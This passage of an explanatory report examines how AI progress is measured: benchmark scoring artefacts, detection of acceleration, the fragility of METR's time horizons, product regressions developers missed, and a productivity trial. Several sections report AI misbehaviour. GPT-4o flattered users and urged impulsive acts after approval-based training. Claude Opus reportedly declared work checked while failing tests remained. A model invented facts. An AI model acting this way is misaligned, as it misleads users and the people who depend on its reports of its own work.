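A scoring rule can also produce the opposite error, making steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all ten right to earn any credit, and its errors are independent. Its chance of success is then its accuracy on a single step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
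|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

Accuracy on each step rises by 10 points per row. Someone who sees only the other column would conclude that the model made no progress for a long time and then suddenly learned the task.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger models suddenly succeeded. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the scoring. On one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they rescored arithmetic problems by how many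 digits a model got wrong, the improvement was smooth.

Later work partly supported both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until that measure passed a certain point, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit, so the choice of scoring rule can't explain every jump. And a user who needs a correct sum has no use for a nearly correct one. In the terms used here, many emergent abilities were threshold crossings, which were real changes in usefulness but poor evidence of a step in capability.

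Strict scoring can be useful when ordinary scores are close to 100%. Suppose one model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly on a single try, and its successor has a 99% chance. If a test gives credit only for ten correct answers in a row to the same question, and errors are independent, the score rises from 74% to 90%.

The difference matters when comparing scores with users' reports. The rise on a single try looks negligible, but it removes two-thirds of the failures. A programmer who no longer has to check every line would notice that at once. The strict score has more room to show the improvement, but it can also make it look more sudden than it was, as the ten-step task can.

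### Finding a bend in the trend

After the index assigns each model a capability score, the detection procedure uses only the models that were the best when they came out. It fits two straight lines to their scores over time, with the slope changing at whichever date best fits the data. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one and reports an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a set threshold, such as 2.

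To test this, the researchers simulated models and benchmarks. In a typical run, about 600 models appeared over ten years. Their pace of improvement doubled at the start of 2027, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks. The procedure had to estimate the models' capabilities and detect the acceleration from the scores alone.

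Detection took two to three months because a faster trend starts out close to the old one. If the rate of progress doubles from 0.55 to 1.10 units a year, the best model is only 0.05 units above the old trend after one month and 0.14 units above it after three. The researchers give 0.05 as an example value for the random scatter in a model's capability. The gap is therefore no larger than the scatter after one month, but nearly three times as large after three.

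Noise affected the speed of detection more than anything else the researchers varied. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, even between a doubling and an eightfold rise, probably because the procedure can't estimate a new slope until several new leading models have come out, however good they are.

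The estimated detection time of two to three months is probably optimistic. The simulated progress followed two straight lines, and real progress may not. The printed formula for the simulated data also adds noise before the acceleration but none after it. If the simulation used the formula as printed, the new slope was easier to estimate than it would be in practice.

### What an alarm is worth

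The false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and on how long the procedure had been running. The researchers conclude that an alarm should prompt further investigation rather than be taken as proof.

An alarm is weak evidence of an acceleration. The researchers give no single hit rate, but even if the procedure caught every real doubling of pace, the likelihood ratio at the average false alarm rate would be 1/0.38, or about 2.6. An observer who had put the chance of an acceleration at 10% should then raise it to about 23% after an alarm. At the lowest false alarm rate in the simulations, the chance would rise only to 44%.

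The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. If the procedure detects 90% of real accelerations and raises no alarm in 62% of the histories without an acceleration, the likelihood ratio for no alarm is 0.10/0.62, or about 0.16. This lowers the same observer's probability of an acceleration from 10% to under 2%. An index of this kind is therefore better at casting doubt on a report of a general acceleration than at confirming one, but only if the supposed acceleration began at least three months ago and the benchmarks still had room to register it.

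The researchers call their method ad hoc and suggest looking to sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that arrive one observation at a time. The best-known method for detecting a change in such data is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories. CUSUM adds up small deviations from the expected value until the total is too large to attribute to chance.

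To apply CUSUM to AI, a monitor would first forecast capability from the old trend. For each new leading model, they would calculate how far its capability is above the forecast and divide this by the usual noise. They would then subtract an allowance, commonly 0.5, and add the result to a running total, which they would reset to zero if it turned negative. The total triggers an alarm when it passes a limit, commonly 4 or 5. The table shows the total's average path if one leading model comes out each month and the pace doubles from 0.55 to 1.10 units a year.

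| Months since the pace doubled | Distance above the old trend, in units of noise | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 7.2 |

With a limit of 5, the alarm sounds in the fourth month, slightly later than with the researchers' procedure, but whoever monitors the index can choose the false alarm rate by setting the limit. With these settings and ideal data, false alarms come hundreds of observations apart.

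Real data are far from ideal, mainly because nobody knows the old trend exactly. The 95% confidence interval for the usual pace runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. If the true pace had been 0.67 all along and the monitor assumed 0.55, each new model would score a little further above the forecast, and the alarm would sound in the tenth month even though the pace had not changed. A monitor could guard against this by updating the forecast as new scores arrive, but a forecast that adapts too quickly would also adjust to a real acceleration, and the monitor could miss it.

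### The acceleration of 2024

When the researchers ran their procedure on real scores, it placed a bend in April 2024. The best models' annual gain rose from 0.352 units before the bend to 0.689 after it, a factor of 1.95. This was just short of the procedure's threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detected acceleration. With data from before 2023 included, the ratio was about 1.7. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar ratio for Anthropic's models over a later period.

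A ratio of 1.95 is no weaker as evidence than a ratio of 2.01, and other data also suggest an acceleration. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had been doubling every seven months, but in 2024 the doubling time seemed to shorten to about four months, a speed-up of about 1.75 times. The researchers found little sign that developers had inflated the index by training for well-known tests. Models' capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had reported than on ones they had not. This difference equals two to three months of progress and could easily be due to chance.

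Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's forecasts for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. This is stricter than fitting a curve to all the data, because a flexible curve can follow past scores closely and still predict badly.

| Measure | What it covers | Evidence of acceleration |
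|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Strong |
| METR time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) | Mostly programming tasks | Strong |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 | Unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | None |

On the three measures that accelerated, two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer, and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. So 2024 brought both a jump and an acceleration, as in most of the historical cases that Grace counted.

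The earlier procedure may have dated the bend to April, months before the first reasoning models came out, because it fitted two lines that have to meet, which can't show a step. If capability jumps in the autumn, the best fit may bend upward in the spring to reach the higher level by then.

Epoch AI also qualifies its result. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data can't determine the exact growth rate. All three measures that accelerated lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. WeirdML showed no acceleration. The speed-up may have been confined to that kind of task, or WeirdML may have too little data to show it, with only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

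The real acceleration took much longer to establish than the simulated ones. METR's original report, in March 2025, noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but that estimate was driven by only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the later figures. An update with more tasks in January 2026 confirmed a faster pace of about ten times a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's comparison of curves followed in April, about a year and a half after the first reasoning models. For much of that time, a user who said progress had sped up could not have cited a firm statistical result.

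### How METR fits a time horizon

The time horizon uses almost the same equation as the index, but human working time takes the place of difficulty. The current version, as METR describes it, models the chance that an AI completes a task as:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person and h is the model's time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, it should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

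To get the human times, METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to attempt the tasks under timed conditions and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then makes several attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then chooses the values of h and β that make these results most probable.

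The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a four-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, and it can't do every four-hour task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeds at roughly a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest.

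### Why the error bars widen

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model completes nearly all the long tasks, few failures remain, and the estimate depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. A January 2026 update enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but METR (2026) counted only 31 that take people eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of those.

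Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a gap of about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. A single new model could therefore be a year ahead of the trend without METR being able to show it. When METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

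In a small suite, one task can change a model's estimated horizon substantially. An invented example has four one-hour tasks, four four-hour tasks and two 16-hour tasks, with the slope fixed at 1. If a model completes five of the ten tasks, the best estimate of its horizon is about 3.0 hours. If it completes six, the estimate is 4.9 hours. The extra success raises the estimate by about two-thirds, which is equivalent to more than two months of progress at the recent pace. METR's suite is much larger, but near its upper end only a few tasks can distinguish the best models from one another.

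The real suite has the same sensitivity. When METR left out the 34 tasks whose details are public, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. A person who used Opus 4.6 for that kind of work could reasonably have reported a much larger leap than someone who used it for something else.

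Easy tasks can also distort the result. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

### Trend, level and scale

These problems affect the trend less than they affect any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that accounts for uncertainty in the human times, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles,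 but the ratio between one model and the next stays the same.

An error that grows with task length is a bigger problem for detecting an acceleration. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the measured times for the longest tasks would be shorter than a typical expert needs, and the measured trend would be too slow.

The time-horizon scale can also make progress appear to accelerate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 minutes with a fairly small gain in ability, while the next tenfold increase,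 to five hours, takes a much larger gain.

The best models had reached about 50 minutes by March 2025, so they had crossed the flat stretch not long before, and this may explain some of the apparent speed-up of 2024. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the capability index doesn't use human working times and shows a similar acceleration. Fithian's result is also a reason not to dismiss the most recent progress, since each further doubling now takes more ability than it did in the flat stretch.

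### Longer tasks and slower feedback

By late 2026, METR needed a new task suite. Building one can take thousands of hours of skilled work, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours. And if time horizons double every 3.6 months, making the tasks twice as long extends the suite's useful life by less than four months.

METR released its update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered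 none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work whose success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. Such work is also harder to benchmark. Tests that a computer can mark in seconds are easy to run on every new model, so an index built from them mostly covers the work that developers can most easily train models to do.

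A benchmark that is almost too easy for a model can still reveal a very large departure from the trend, even if it can't show how large. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a suite for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored so close to the maximum that its time horizon could only be estimated as somewhere between eight minutes and an hour. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, predicted that such horizons would pass seven minutes by 2028. The low end of Astra's range already exceeded that in September 2026.

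A top score on an index doesn't guarantee comparable results at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index may still have ranked them correctly, since a model can improve a great deal without meeting an employer's standard.

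*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the stronger claim that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of AI progress as well as the level of capability. Naam compared time horizons projected from Epoch AI's index with internal OpenAI and Google figures for the length of task their models complete 80% of the time. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap is expected, because real tasks are messier than test tasks and the longer figures are extrapolations. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. A constant difference in messiness can't explain the slower growth, though four months at one company is a short record for estimating a trend.

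## Sudden changes for the worse that people noticed and tests missed

When users and benchmarks disagree about a model, there is usually no way to establish which was right. Three incidents in 2025 and 2026 are exceptions. In each, an AI product suddenly got worse, people complained although the developer's tests had looked acceptable, and the developer later published the cause with dates. These published accounts let us compare what people reported with what had happened.

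All three incidents were drops in quality or unwelcome shifts in behaviour, not gains in capability. They can still show whether people notice a sudden, unannounced change and whether a broad set of tests can miss one. But a loss is easier to notice than a gain. A programmer can readily see that a tool fails at something it did yesterday, but a new ability goes unnoticed until someone tries a task the tool used to fail. Developers also advertise improvements, so users expect gains before they see them, whereas nobody had told users to expect these drops. Because the developers confirmed a fault in all three cases, the incidents can't show how often people raise false alarms.

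### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it gave answers likely to please users even when those answers were bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

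OpenAI's automated tests of the update in mathematics, coding and general usefulness mostly looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test results and launched the update.

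By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

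This also explains why the A/B test was a poor safeguard. It relied partly on the same kind of ratings, and a model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval. Before launch, OpenAI ran no automated test for sycophancy, even though its published principles for its models discourage it. The favourable results were therefore little evidence against the testers' doubts.

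The testers had sensed that something was wrong but could not say what, the kind of expert intuition that Kahneman and Klein trust most. But OpenAI does not report how many testers had doubts, or how often they had felt the same about harmless updates. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the testers had felt uneasy about all of them, their unease in April would have been weak evidence of a problem.

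OpenAI nevertheless changed its launch process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. It advised being critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing, which is close to what Bezos concluded from his phone call.

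### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube by late August, and some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the models or had secretly changed them. On 17 September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirmed the decline but attributed it to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

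On 5 August, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could accept much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

A faulty server setting introduced on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. At about the same time, new code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from a list of likely candidates. The bug sometimes removed the most likely candidate, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next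 time.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average score would probably also have hidden the early routing error. If a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed and 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average success rate falls by 0.16 points. On a 1,000-question test with a score of about 80%, chance typically shifts the score by about 1.3 points, eight times as much. In the worst hour, the average would have fallen by 3.2 points, but a test could have detected this only if it had run during that hour through the same servers.

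The drop could be much larger for individual users than on average. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one misrouted message, and some had many in a row. In the example above, those users would have seen the full 20-point drop while most others saw none. Users' reports therefore contradicted each other and looked like random variation to Anthropic's engineers.

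Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce. Examples that users sent in gave Anthropic evidence it could not easily collect itself. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for "detailed community reports" that helped it find and isolate the bugs. For example, after Anthropic had dealt with the compiler bug in its Haiku 3.5 model, users described problems with Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and the company reversed the change there too.

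Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and fixed the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Anthropic might have been faster if it had compared the dates of complaints with the dates of its own changes. Negative reports surged on 29 August, the day of the routine server change, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two.

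Besides better evaluations, another possible remedy was unit tests, which check one small part of a program directly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment by Mike Hearn on the apparent lack of them. A unit test could check that the most likely piece of text was still on the list, whereas a benchmark can reveal the compiler bug only if the bug lowers the score.

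### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began to complain that it had become less intelligent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Laurenzo supported this with an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions by the model, such as opening or editing a file). According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the analysis showed that Claude had gone from researching code before changing it to editing straight away.

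On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Dates | Effect | Why Anthropic did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Its tests showed a slight loss, which it accepted in return for speed |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | The bug arose only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
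| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April to 20 April | Worse code | Weeks of testing showed no decline, but one of a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop |

None of these changes altered the underlying models or the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. An outsider who ran a benchmark through the API would therefore have found no decline. That result would have been correct for the API, but users were complaining about a different product.

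Many of Anthropic's staff also used internal versions of Claude Code rather than the public one. The bug that deleted reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use inside the company. A test that begins every task in a new session would never trigger it. Anthropic describes resumed sessions as a corner case, but some heavy users resume sessions routinely. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, had 11 sessions open when he wrote about the bug, after closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

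Anthropic knew that the lower reasoning setting reduced quality and told users about the new setting, but thought that most would prefer the extra speed. The change lasted 34 days, longer than any other in the three incidents, because the company took that long to accept that users disagreed. Even a slight average loss of quality can leave the model unable to do a demanding task that a user could previously rely on it for.

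Users were also better at describing symptoms than at finding causes. Laurenzo concluded that the model's depth of reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the tool had begun to leave the model's reasoning out of stored transcripts, which had probably distorted the analysis. He accepted that two other changes would have reduced the amount of reasoning. On 9 February, the model began to set the length of its own reasoning. The lower default setting came in early March, too late to explain a fall by late February.

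Anthropic's postmortem may be incomplete, because it does not list the February change as a cause even though Cherny found evidence that it contributed. Cherny read five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all used the high reasoning setting. The model had invented facts, such as a software version, on turns where it did no reasoning, but answered correctly on turns where it reasoned deeply.

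The size of the decline is even less clear. The chief executive of TrustedSec, a security company, said it had measured a 47% drop in code quality (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Anthropic's 3% figure comes from one test of one of the three changes, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

Nolan reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users said the company had "gaslit" them. On 16 April, a week before the postmortem, Axios mentioned another theory, that people had got used to a tool that once felt magical. There were real faults in this case, but the theory was reasonable because users had complained about earlier models too.

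### Had GPT-4 got worse?

In the spring and summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse, but OpenAI denied having degraded it. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. The researchers asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

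Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that neither version was checking for factors. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They also criticised the paper's coding test, which counted an answer as a failure if it had any explanatory text around the code.

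Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites. The June version still did much worse, answering 51.1% correctly, compared with 84.0% for the March version. They asked both versions to think step by step. The March version wrote an average of 638 characters per answer. The June version wrote about four, enough for little more than "No", and called almost every number composite.

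The choice of composite numbers probably explains why the March version seemed competent in one test and hopeless in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30, which are hard to recognise as composite. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even.

Both sides agreed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected to calling this a loss of capability. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from an expensive initial training run that developers do not repeat, while cheaper later training changes how it responds. They accepted that users may hardly notice the difference, since a prompt that used to work stops working in either case. Users in 2023 may therefore have been right that something had changed, but nobody had shown that GPT-4 had become less capable.

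Models' behaviour still changes without a change of name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Rising standards and constant complaints

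Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were seeing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) has since provided good evidence that people's standards do rise. The researchers analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. They used only votes on models whose versions never changed, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the voters, their questions or the website.

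For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that people had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in a pair won just as often as before, so people's higher standards had not changed which model they thought was better.

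The researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions and for changes to the website. Their data did not include the text of the questions, so they could not rule out that people had begun to ask harder ones in ways the difficulty labels did not capture. Even so, the result means complaints about a model can increase when the model has not changed.

Users' rising standards can also hide gains. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% in votes against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4% at the start of the period to 20.6% at the end. Someone who tracked only that share would have concluded that AI had not improved in 15 months.

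Complaints on social media are an even poorer guide to capability. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,000 Reddit posts about AI systems from October 2022 to December 2025. Of the posts they classified by attitude to a model, 38% were negative and 20% positive. The negative share for OpenAI rose from 27% to 46% while its models improved greatly. Opinion worsened most after the release of DeepSeek's R1 because users worried about censorship, access and reliability, even though they praised its engineering.

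Complaints from August and September 2026 give an idea of how noisy user reports now are. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) reports that in one week in late August, users called Perplexity lazy and DeepSeek "nerfed", accused Google of abandoning a favourite Gemini model and said that Claude had turned terse. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which one user called "absolutely horrendous" while another called Fable "the most powerful programming model" (The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026)). By 11 September, users were saying that models felt worse than a few months earlier but that nobody could prove it, because companies change them without notice (The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026)). The site exists to document AI's downsides, so it is not a fair sample of opinion, but it shows how easy it is to find complaints about almost any product.

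A complaint of decline is therefore very weak evidence by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that users complain after every release with a real fault and after 90% of releases without one. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so an observer who thought the chance of a fault was 10% should raise it only to 11%. To be useful, a complaint needs some feature that is much rarer when the release has no fault than when it has one.

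### What set the true reports apart

The reports that helped Anthropic were specific. Thai characters in an English answer are a fault by any reader's standards, while "Claude feels worse" could describe a bug, a bad day or a harder task. Many of the helpful reports were also reproducible or came with records that an engineer could examine. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the faults of 2026 because users submitted problems through the tool's feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online".

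Heavy users were especially useful for detecting these declines. They repeat similar work every day, which gives them a baseline, and they use the long or resumed sessions that short tests leave out. Laurenzo could compare thousands of sessions, while an occasional user has only a vague memory of how good the last answer was.

The timing of the complaints also mattered. In August 2025 they became more frequent and persistent over several weeks, and surged on the day the routing error spread. Rising standards can't explain that surge, because at the rate Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured, they would add only about 0.4 percentage points a week to the share of votes that reject both answers. Annoyance at a new release should also fade as people adjust to the model, unless something is wrong with it. But a viral post can cause a surge too, so rising complaints are much better evidence if the users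 found the problem independently.

If reports with all these features follow 60% of real faults and only 5% of releases without one, the likelihood ratio is 12, and the observer's estimate rises from 10% to 57%. These figures are also invented, and nobody has tested the features on a new set of complaints. The features come from incidents that developers confirmed, which leave out any fault that nobody found.

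Some of the September 2026 complaints were specific enough to investigate. One user said Claude Opus checked its work by searching the test results for the word "PASS", and so missed four tests that had failed (The AI Downside). Anyone with access to the model could give it a project with four failing tests and see whether it made the same mistake. If it did, giving the same project to an older version of the model would show whether the behaviour was new.

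These criteria would also have rejected some true reports. In the first weeks of August 2025, when the routing error affected fewer than one request in a hundred, there were too few complaints to stand out. The GPT-4o testers' remark that the model "felt" slightly off was neither specific nor reproducible. But judging model behaviour was their job, and they had examined the model before the public could influence them. A vague doubt from such testers can justify a short delay while someone works out what to test, though the same remark in a forum on launch day would not.

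## Programmers who misjudged how much AI sped them up

People have a worse record at estimating how much AI helps them than at reporting faults in AI products, where they were sometimes right when the developer's tests were wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. Afterwards, the programmers believed AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but the tasks had taken about 19% longer with it.

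### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to its code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

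Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecast, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and no generative AI on the other 110. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available. The tasks took two hours on average.

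Developers in METR's study defined their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, and METR then measured how long the tasks took. This order matters because AI can inflate other measures of output. For example, a developer can write longer code for the same job or split one change into several.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting the result | 39% less |
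| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% more) |

The outside experts knew the design of the study and could earn $50 or more for an accurate forecast, but they were further off than the developers.

To get the measured result, the researchers fitted this equation to all 246 tasks:

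log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

The change in time is then e^b − 1. The equation includes the forecast because it indicates how hard a task was. A simple comparison of averages gives a slowdown of 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Correcting for this reduces the slowdown to 19%. So if a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers on average believed that AI had cut it to 80 minutes, when it had actually taken 119.

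### Why the developers could not tell

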